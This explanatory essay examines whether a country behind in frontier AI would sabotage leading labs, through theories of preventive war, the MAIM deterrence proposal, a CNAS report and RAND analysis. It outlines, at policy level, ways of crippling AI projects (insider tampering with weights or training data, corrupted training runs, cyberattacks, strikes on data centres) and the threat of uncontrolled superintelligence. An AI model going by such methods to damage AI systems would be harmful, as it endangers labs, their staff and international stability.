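# Why a country behind in frontier AI might sabotage the leading labs

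## The terms and the logic of preventive attack

Governments have come to treat artificial intelligence as a source of national power, and the two leading AI states, the United States and China, are strategic rivals. Most writing about their rivalry focuses on who will win, but a smaller body of work, much of it by scholars of war, covers what the state that expects to lose might do while it still has time to act.

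In the kind of case these scholars have in mind, one state's AI companies are some months ahead of everyone else's. A rival government could live with that gap, but it has come to believe the gap will soon be impossible to close. It can try to copy the leader's work. It can race by spending more on its own chips, power supply and researchers. It can bargain, offering something of value in return for limits on what the leader builds or for a share in the results. Or it can disrupt the leader's programme to slow it down. The hard question is when a government would choose disruption over the other three, given the risk of retaliation.

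### What the states are competing over

A frontier lab is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It makes a model through a training run, a computation on many chips. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as a file, so a thief who copies the file has the model. Because a training run takes a long time and happens in a known place, an attacker can interrupt or corrupt it.

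A lagging power is a state whose best AI systems are behind a rival's, or which believes they are. The definition includes belief because governments act on the gap they perceive, which may differ from any measured gap.

States might be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses a working definition of AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. Neither term has a precise threshold, and The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that nobody really knows how to define AGI. Two governments looking at the same system could therefore disagree about whether a rival had reached it.

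These systems matter to war and peace because they might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance too. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage, though subnuclear dominance might frighten a rival enough to attack.

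### Copying a rival and damaging it

Espionage, theft and sabotage help the lagging power in different ways, though news reports tend to conflate them because all three can begin with the same break-in. Through espionage, the lagging power learns what the leader is doing and how, including which research ideas worked. Through theft, it obtains assets such as the weights or the code. Both improve its own AI capabilities, as does distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model to copy its abilities. Sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to a rival's AI development, sets the rival back without improving the saboteur's own capabilities.

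Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that within a few years, American labs' lead in algorithms would give them the same benefit as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, and that China could erase that lead by stealing the algorithms. Stealing the weights of a model able to do AI research would help even more, because the thief could skip the training run and immediately use the model to help develop the next one. A thief less cautious than the lab might then overtake it.

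But copying usually lets a state catch up only to where the leader was on the day of the theft. If the leader is twelve months ahead, stolen weights might close the gap at once, but it would start to reopen the next day if the leader's research were faster. Sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would halve the gap, but it would not help the lagging state build anything better, and it would not slow a third state. A government that can steal what it needs therefore has little reason to sabotage a rival. Sabotage looks attractive mainly where copying is impossible or where a copy would come too late.

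### Prevention and pre-emption

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack targets a rival who seems about to strike. According to History News Network, legal texts usually present Israel's attack on Arab forces in 1967 as the classic case of justifiable pre-emption, while Sparta's decision to fight a growing Athens in the fifth century BC was preventive. International law can permit pre-emption, but prevention has a much weaker legal claim because the threat lies years ahead and may never come.

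Pre-emptive and preventive attacks also differ in motive. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy describes pre-emptors as states that do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want war soon because they fear a worse war, or a worse position, later. He sums up the preventive reasoning as "better now than later".

Writers on AI often blur the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the years before one state builds superintelligence, which Levy would call preventive. The difference affects which remedies work. Pre-emption is a problem of first-strike advantage, in which two states might both prefer peace but neither can trust the other not to attack first. Holding fire longer, or making weapons harder to destroy in a first strike, eases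 that fear. It does little to reassure a government that fears its rival will be far stronger in two years.

Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for open military force. He lists covert action, building up arms and finding allies as alternative ways to forestall decline. A missile strike on a data centre would therefore count as preventive war under his definition, but secret sabotage of a training run would not, even though it has the same motive.

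### The commitment problem

Most of this literature still rests on the argument in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the puzzle of why two states would not simply make a deal. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both better off than war. Fearon imagines two parties bargaining over $100, who can instead pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

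Fearon thinks only two things plausibly stop rational states from finding such a split. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He attributes preventive war to the second problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A is rising and state B is declining. Every year they divide something worth 1. Each values a share next year at 90 per cent of the same share this year, so having all of it for ever is worth 10. If they fight this year, A has a 30 per cent chance of winning everything for good, and if they fight in any later year, it has an 80 per cent chance. B suffers a one-off loss of 1 if there is a war.

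If B fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10 but loses 1 by fighting, so its expected gain is 6. A permanent split that gave A 35 per cent and B 65 per cent would be worth 3.5 to A and 6.5 to B, more than either could expect from fighting this year. Both know that the split is better for each of them than war.

By next year, B's prospects in a war will be so poor that it would accept 10 per cent a year rather than fight, so A can demand the other 90. A can promise to take only 35 per cent, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. B can see this in advance. Even if A hands over everything this year, B gets 1 now and the equivalent of 0.9 from all the years after, a total of 1.9, compared with 6 from fighting. So B attacks, and both end up with less than the split would have given them.

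Fearon states the general condition as δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight each state puts on the next period compared with this one. A declining state has reason to attack when the power it expects to lose is large relative to its cost of war. If A's chance had risen only from 30 to 32 per cent in the example, giving way would have been worth about 6.2 to B, and peace would have held.

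B can have reason to attack A even if it does not expect A to attack first. In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil supply would have had great leverage over it. B can have this reason even if it does not think A unusually greedy and the two agree completely about who is stronger and what each wants. This weakens the hope that better communication between Washington and Beijing would remove the danger, because a leading state's sincere assurance that it will use superintelligence kindly does not bind the government that controls it five years later.

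In the theory, the rising state may be able to avert the attack by handing over or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. The AI equivalent would be sharing models or computing power, or accepting a cap on them that the rival could check.

The model applies imperfectly to AI because a war in it settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage may only delay the leader, who can rebuild. The historical evidence for the model is also weaker than its logic. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He concludes that preventive reasoning made them much more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. Levy says he can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to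 cause a war.

### Size, cost and uncertainty

Power shifts are common, but few lead to preventive war. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight. Levy lists the conditions that strengthen the motive for preventive war. Larger shifts are more dangerous than smaller ones, and permanent shifts are more dangerous than temporary ones. Levy argues that Britain chose appeasement in the mid-1930s in large part because it believed Germany's gain would be temporary. Speed may matter as well, because a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation. A limited shift can also provoke an attack if it carries the rival over a threshold, and the clearest threshold so far has been the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

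But a state considering a limited strike also has to ask how the victim would respond, whether the strike would really set the programme back, and how soon the victim could rebuild. Levy doubts that the gain would be worth the risk if the victim could rebuild within a few years. He adds that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones whose lead is growing, with Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as the important exception. In textbook cases, the declining state is usually still stronger than its rival, or close to it, and attacks while its advantage lasts, but a state that lags in AI may already be weaker. If so, open war would be a desperate choice, and the lagging state would have more reason to do damage in cheaper and more deniable ways.

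In Fearon's version, the shift in power simply happens, as when a population grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts happen because a state chose to invest in military power, and a rival can try to deter that choice. In their model, if the investment is fully visible, peace prevails because the state knows its rival would attack before the investment paid off, and so does not invest. Deterrence works only if the threat is believable, which requires the expected shift to be large relative to the cost of war. If the investment can escape notice, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that anything is being built. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary for general readers, recounts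 how Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed at a nuclear programme that did not exist.

Both halves of that argument apply to AI. Labs choose to build frontier systems, so in principle a rival could deter them. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a model that will change the balance of power, so a rival government may know that the investment is huge without knowing its purpose.

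Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops a different assumption, that states know how far power will shift, and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict. The two findings are compatible because doubt about whether a rival has a secret programme gives a state a reason to strike on suspicion, while doubt about how much a known programme will achieve gives it a reason to wait. A state behind in AI would probably have both doubts, and neither model shows which would matter more.

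### Why AI might bring a sudden shift

This would matter less if AI changed the balance of power as slowly as most technologies do. *Situational Awareness* grants that a state that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. The essay's case that AI is different depends on AI research being automated. Human researchers now set the pace of progress. If a model could do their work, a lab could run many copies of it day and night, and the copies would help build a better model, which would do research faster still. Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that a lead of months would be decisive in such an "intelligence explosion", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones.

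Aschenbrenner then has to show that better AI would lead to military dominance. He cites the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, since AI scientists would get through decades of weapons research in that time, perhaps enough to find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. The comparison shows the value of a 20-year lead in weapons, but it isn't evidence that a two-year lead in AI would produce one, which is the point in dispute. New weapons would still have to be built and tested, and Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down.

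Other analysts hold weaker forms of the same view. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose a deterrence regime of mutual sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

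The argument for sabotage depends on the premise that AI will shift power suddenly, and nobody has yet observed such a shift. If the premise is true, almost every condition on Levy's list favours attack, because the shift would be very large, fast and possibly permanent, and would carry the leader over a threshold. If AI gains instead spread to followers within months, as a lagging power might reasonably hope, the expected fall in power is small and Fearon's condition is not met. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume to which Fearon contributed, considers the related question of whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. During that period, a government cannot know whether the premise is true, but if it believes the premise, it has the motive for a preventive attack even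 if the leader is nowhere near superintelligence.

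## The case that a lagging power will turn to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government with that motive would act on it. The paper is the best-known case for expecting sabotage from a state that falls behind in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs.

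### Why a rival would fear both success and failure

Suppose one state races to build superintelligence while another watches. If the first state keeps control of the system, it can dictate terms to everyone else, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the other states to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. If the first state loses control, a system more capable than any human institution will pursue aims that nobody chose, which endangers the state that built it as well as its rivals. The watching state is in danger either way, so it can decide to stop the project without working out which outcome is more likely. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post summarising their paper, concludes that states trying to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects".

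Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", which is much the same as Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this labour sped up progress only tenfold, the developer would get through a decade of AI research in a year. It would also have a tenth of the usual time to notice problems, and a developer that feared a competitor might not want to stop and check.

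A government that fears a rival's victory can ease that fear by stealing the model or bargaining for a share of the benefits. Neither helps a government that fears an uncontrolled AI. A stolen copy would be as hard to control as the original, and there would then be two of them. A state with this fear therefore has a reason for sabotage even if it could steal the model, and the reason applies to the leader's allies as much as to its enemies. The danger of losing control may also leave more room for a deal, because the leader would be a victim too and should also want to prevent it.

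The argument is weaker than it looks because it does not cover every outcome. The project might fail, or it might produce a system that is useful and obedient but gives no decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by specifying that the AI must be powerful, but a rival government cannot know in advance how powerful the AI will be. If that government thought the project would most likely fail, it would have much less reason to risk a confrontation.

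### Why they call sabotage the default

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that each AI superpower could already cripple the other's projects and would have reason to do so. They are describing the current situation, not recommending that states start threatening each other's data centres. Both countries have intelligence agencies, hackers and long-range missiles, all acquired for other purposes. Sabotage therefore requires no new treaty or weapon. Large data centres stand above ground, and the paper argues that current defences cannot protect them there from hypersonic missiles. Labs also employ many people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or blackmail. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also reads the paper as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence.

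Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course as nuclear weapons in the Cold War, with an early attempt at monopoly giving way to an acceptance that each side is vulnerable. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. This situation arose because both sides had built large arsenals, whether or not either liked the result.

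The paper's recommendations concern how to keep the situation stable. It says states should spell out which projects they would attack and which they would tolerate, so that an ordinary commercial data centre does not trigger a crisis. They should get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have an alternative to missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities, without trying to put them beyond a rival's reach, and let rivals verify what goes on inside. The length of this list suggests that only the ability to do harm exists by default. A rival with that ability but no agreed limits might attack too early or attack the wrong target.

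The claim is also hard to test. Several American labs say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and the prospect of foreign sabotage has not visibly stopped them. A supporter of MAIM could answer that no lab has yet come close enough to provoke an attack. This may be right, but then the present calm is consistent with either a working deterrence regime or no regime.

The paper mainly argues against a state-run "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the plan assumes rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of human extinction, rather than act to prevent either.

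An American state project to build AGI would provoke a rival more than private labs already do, partly because it would remove the doubt about what the data centres are for. Once the American government declares that it is racing to AGI and gathers researchers and chips to do so, a foreign government can no longer assume that most of the chips are serving customers, and the finished system would presumably go straight to the armed forces. The project would also be a concentrated target. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the investment would be large and visible, and a threat to strike should be most effective at discouraging that kind of investment.

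The original Manhattan Project faced neither problem to the same degree. Germany and Japan could not bomb the laboratories in New Mexico and Tennessee, whereas China could probably reach an American data centre, at least through the centre's networks. But state control could make an international agreement easier, because a government can sign for a programme it runs and admit inspectors, while it may find it harder to commit a dozen private companies to the same terms.

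### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from the least to the most provocative. American nuclear strategists popularised the idea in the 1960s to think about how a crisis might grow into a war, and where it might stop. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to attacks on AI projects, which they call "maiming attacks".

Espionage is the mildest hostile step a lagging power can take. It does no damage, and states routinely tolerate it, but a saboteur needs the information it provides to choose targets. Theft and sabotage can begin with the same break-in, so a lab that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell which one the intruder plans.

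The next step is covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with a model's weights, its training data or the factories that make its chips, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If the sabotage is done well, the lab can't be sure it was attacked, because training runs also go wrong by themselves. This uncertainty helps a state that only wants to delay its rival, but it makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent, because a lab that blames its own engineers won't see the failure as a warning.

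If covert methods prove too weak, the attacker can turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on the systems that cool the chips or on nearby power plants. These attacks do more damage more quickly, but the victim knows it is under attack and can probably guess who is responsible, and everyone else can see the result.

Kinetic attacks, meaning physical destruction with missiles, drones or bombs, are a further escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders would consider bombing a data centre if everything else had failed, on the grounds that letting one state dominate or destroy the world would be worse. They think such attacks are probably unnecessary, because they expect less severe measures to be enough.

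The top rung of the escalation ladder is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, such as its rival's military forces or economy. The dispute then merges with any other conflicts between the two countries, which for the United States and China could escalate to nuclear war.

A leading country that made its networks impossible to penetrate could still be attacked with missiles, so better network security alone cannot guarantee that its project survives. It might even leave a rival with only violent options.

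An attacker also needs time to climb the escalation ladder. Recruiting an insider can take years, and the attacker must wait to learn whether corrupting a training run has set the rival back. A government that believed it had only weeks left might skip the covert stage. This would make the crisis most dangerous in the scenario that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues, a tenfold speedup in AI research.

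### How the threat alone could deter

The paper's summary describes states threatening to sabotage dangerous projects as a deterrent, while *On the rationality of deterring ASI* describes them sabotaging such projects preventively. If the threat works, the leader never makes its bid and no attack takes place, whereas states that attack whenever they feel threatened will carry out a series of raids. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will be enough, but they need it to be believable, because a leader that expected its rival to do nothing would have no reason to hold back.

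The leader is supposed to reason that a superintelligence project would cost an enormous amount of money, and that if a rival is going to disable it before it pays off, the money will be wasted and relations will be worse than before. The leader would therefore prefer to develop AI more slowly, in a way that rivals can observe and live with.

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. A state that launches a nuclear attack may well destroy its targets, but it will lose its own cities afterwards. MAIM works mainly by denial, meaning the leader does not get what it wanted. Denial usually means defence, such as a fortified border that persuades an invader it would not get through, but under MAIM the state doing the denying has to attack.

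Sabotage that only stops the project has to be very reliable to deter the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strategic monopoly would be worth 100 to the leader and that the project costs 20. The leader gains 80 if the sabotage fails and loses 20 if it succeeds, so the project is worth attempting unless the rival has at least an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. By contrast, if a state hopes to gain 100 from a nuclear attack but would lose 10,000 in retaliation, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to make the attack not worthwhile.

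So when the prize is very large, denial on its own deters only if it is close to certain, and MAIM depends heavily on the "assured" in its name. The threat of wider hostilities, at the top of the escalation ladder, partly makes up for denial that is less than certain. If stopping the project also led to wider hostilities in which the leader lost another 300, any chance of being stopped above 20 per cent would deter it. But wider hostilities would hurt the attacker too, and the leader may doubt that the attacker would go through with them.

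MAIM is more believable than the nuclear threat in one respect. A state that disables a rival's superintelligence project gets something it badly wants, whereas retaliating for a nuclear strike does not bring back the destroyed cities, and strategists have long worried that a national leader might see no point in it. In other respects MAIM is less believable. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that it has been attacked, but one that sabotages an AI project has to strike first, based on a judgement about what a computer system will be able to do. It also has to act before the rival has a system capable of protecting the project, because the threat then loses its force, while a nuclear arsenal goes on deterring for decades.

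### The same argument with the United States behind

In most writing on the subject, the United States leads and China is the country tempted to attack. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China led. Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific security programme at CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He was earlier a national security adviser to Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's adviser"), a Bulgarian news article.

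Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how the two countries would behave in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together, since AGI might not arrive at a single moment that outsiders could observe.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that a state that is behind could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, partly because states now treat them to some extent as normal conduct below the threshold of war, according to Dir.bg. He puts bombs and missiles last, writing that this option "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He also notes that "data centers can be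 bombed with conventional munitions", according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which takes the quote from the American site Futurism. Bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

These steps are close to the middle of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder, in the same order and for much the same reasons. The quoted passage on sabotage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems" without naming a country, which suggests that Stokes was describing what any second-place state could do.

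His recommendations to the American government are milder than his list of options. Two of the nine recommendations in the CNAS report deal directly with a Chinese breakthrough. He recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. The recommendation on theft is firmer, because it calls for preparation, while the exercise might show that Washington should not intervene. This fits the earlier point that a copy is usually worth more to a lagging state than damage to its rival. Two further recommendations would be useful before any decision to act. He wants Washington to have a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and diplomatic channels with allies and with China that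 cover AGI.

At an online event the week after publication, Stokes went a little further and called for planning for an attack, though he did not propose carrying one out. According to Azernews, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting a Chinese AGI effort, and that Washington should begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

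Many headlines blurred the difference between listing military strikes as an option and recommending them. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) at least kept the word "consider". The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centres", which turns the last and most dangerous item on a list into the recommendation. TechRadar reported that Stokes thinks AGI is inevitable, but according to the CNAS summary he makes no judgement about whether or when it will emerge. The coverage had some basis, since he did include bombing among the options and ask agencies to think about what would justify such measures. Dir.bg also fairly criticises him for not working through how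 China would respond to the bombing of its data centres.

### The Chinese reply

In September 2026 *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, ran an editorial against the report. The editorial calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It notes that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and says the implication "needs no elaboration". It also says that CNAS's ideas could become official policy, because CNAS has long advised the US government and one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

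Some of the editorial's criticism rests on an uncharitable reading. It quotes Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and treats this as an admission that he wanted to influence policy from the start. In Dir.bg's account, he meant that policymakers should study how AI works before they plan for it, as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The writers also accuse the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike". By Levy's definitions, an attack to stop China from reaching AGI would be preventive, and so harder to justify in law. Calling it preventive would have made their complaint stronger.

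The editorial is still useful evidence of how such a threat comes across to the country it targets. Its writers responded to a think-tank report with a hint about nuclear war and a promise that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". They called for open international cooperation on AI and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. They did not suggest that China slow its AI work to reassure Washington, which is what MAIM would have a threatened leader do. But a newspaper editorial isn't a military plan, and China was not the leader when it was published. Beijing might react differently to a private warning about a specific project.

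The writers did not say what China should do if the United States were about to build AGI. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn Americans that a rush for superintelligence would invite Chinese sabotage, while Stokes asks Americans to consider sabotaging a Chinese rush for it. Both assume that a rival's lead in AI could be dangerous enough to justify attacking a country that has not attacked anyone.

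This premise is hard to apply to only one side. An American official who finds Stokes's options reasonable for Washington should expect planners in Beijing to be considering something similar now. Someone who thinks it absurd for the United States to risk war over a Chinese data centre should hesitate to assume that China would run the same risk.

Stokes holds the premise less firmly than Hendrycks and colleagues do. In the CNAS summary, he argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still need to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and sometimes this might not work at all. He identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. These include the two dangers in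 *Superintelligence Strategy*, new weapons and loss of control, but he sees limits to all five. He also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley. If he is right, his own scenario is less likely than one in which an American lead frightens China, and the second is the greater concern.

### What the argument takes for granted

Delaney reduces the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* to three claims that lead to two conclusions. The case can also be divided into four things the lagging government would have to believe before it acted: that second place is intolerable, that it can see the danger in time, that sabotage works, and that it can bear the retaliation. If a government were 80 per cent confident of each, and the four were independent, it would be only about 41 per cent confident of them all.

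A lagging power's motive for sabotage is the belief that coming second is intolerable. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race to AGI that suggests this belief matters. Participants debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. How seriously each of them took options that might help American AI but destabilise a crisis depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. This is weak evidence about what a real cabinet would do, because people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences. But it suggests that officials who had seen the same intelligence could split over whether to attack simply because they disagreed about how long a lead in AI would last.

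A government can see the danger in time only if it knows that a project exists, roughly what it can do, and how long remains before it is too late. The participants in the RAND exercise wanted the United States to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI breakthrough gave a durable advantage, which implies that they did not think it already could. Stokes worries about a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China, but a government cannot prevent a breakthrough that surprises it, because it would learn of the model only after training had finished. By then, copies of the weights might already be in several places, and an attack on the training run would achieve nothing.

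Sabotage works only if it delays the leader long enough to matter and the lagging state uses that time to catch up, defend itself or obtain an agreement. Stokes is surely right that ordinary bombs can destroy a data centre, but this might not stop a country with many other data centres and researchers who remember what they were doing.

The mild and violent forms of sabotage differ most in the retaliation they would be likely to provoke. Stokes expects a cyberattack to draw a limited response, and the tone of the Global Times editorial suggests that a missile would not. The effect of expecting only a limited response is clear in game theory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, beginning with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each country does better by acting against the other whatever the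 other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Root finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that both countries end up sabotaging each other.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Now suppose retaliation lowers the payoff for sabotaging alone from 4 to 2. Each country then does better to hold back if the other does, though sabotage is still the better reply to sabotage. Peace is therefore stable as long as each country expects the other to keep it. A one-shot game leaves out later rounds in which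 the victim could retaliate, so it omits much of what would make a government hesitate. The leader in a Prisoner's Dilemma also has as much reason to sabotage as the follower, so Root's opening result does not show that falling behind makes a state more dangerous.

As a project advances, some of the four beliefs also become easier to hold and others harder. Early on, the lagging state has plenty to sabotage and years to do it, but it cannot be sure that the project is a threat, and it would look like an unprovoked aggressor. Later, the threat is plain and a desperate government might accept almost any retaliation, but the leader may have finished training, copied the weights and begun using the model to defend itself. The argument therefore requires a period in between when the danger is clear enough to justify an attack and the project is still fragile enough for the attack to succeed.

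## The case that a lagging power will usually hold back

Several researchers at RAND think most governments would hold back even then. In a 2025 working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask how continued rapid progress in AI would affect relations between states, leaving aside whether AGI is technically close. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

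### The conditions for an attack

Burdette and Demelash draw on Fearon, Levy, and Debs and Monteiro to build a framework of variables that raise or lower the risk of a preventive attack. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430*, an AI research newsletter, that the later RAND version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway.

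A shift in power is more frightening if it is large, fast and lasting. Its speed depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a country's economy and armed forces. If AGI took years to diffuse, the lagging state could hope to catch up before the leader turned its discovery into weapons. It would have no such hope if AGI systems could improve themselves and transform the leader's armed forces within months.

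Whether an attack would work depends on how the leader builds AGI. A project that relies on a few enormous data centres is easier to cripple than one with many spare sites. How much the attacker would suffer is a separate question. Bombing a data centre might work very well and still be a disaster for the attacker if the victim struck back, whereas the attacker might lose almost nothing from a failed attempt to hack the cooling system.

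A government also has to consider whether it will face conflict with the rival whatever it does, including excessive demands once the rival is stronger. A government that expects a war in five years gives up little by fighting now, but one that expects its stronger neighbour to leave it alone would lose a tolerable peace. This may help explain why Britain accepted America's rise, when similar growth in a more hostile power might have led to war.

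An attack makes sense only if all four variables favour it, so the low estimate for war is unsurprising. In the RAND version, as Clark quotes it, leaders who "might roll the iron dice" would have to believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war that is just as fatal. A frightened government might well believe that it faced destruction, but it would find it much harder to believe that it could bomb a nuclear power's data centres without starting a general war.

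### Leaders have a motive too

Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how preventive pressure might lead to war. They compare preventing a monopoly with preserving one, which complicates the simple claim that laggards attack, because only the leader would have a monopoly to preserve.

A state that alone has AGI expects its advantage to shrink when a rival builds its own, so it faces decline in Levy's sense even though it is ahead. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the Perry World House volume that preventive attack could appeal to a state that has AGI and is determined to keep its advantage.

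The four variables suggest why the leader might be more willing to act than the lagging state, and an attack by the leader would be closer to the textbook case of preventive war. The lagging state has to decide before anyone has seen AGI work, based on a forecast about a foreign computer system. A leader with a monopoly on AGI already has the system and knows what it would lose if others had one. Its target is weaker, and AGI might help it find the target's data centres, break into its networks and limit its retaliation.

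A state with both the motive and the strength to attack a rival may still hold back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. That history fits the finding that preventive war is unlikely, whichever state has the motive.

If a monopolist would be tempted to attack rival AI programmes, a state that came second might lose its chance to catch up at all. A government that expected this would have a stronger reason to sabotage the leader before it gained a monopoly. Laggards could therefore still be dangerous, but a theory of AI sabotage that covers only them omits the monopolist, which Burdette and Demelash think is more likely to attack.

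### How much depends on belief

The working paper and the RAND version make the same comparison in different terms. In the working paper's abstract, Burdette and Demelash refer throughout to preventive war. The abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also opens with the question of whether the race will make war more likely, but its framework is about "preventive military action". It reports a low absolute probability of war, then compares the two motives for "preventive attacks". The later RAND comparison is broader because an attack can fall well short of war.

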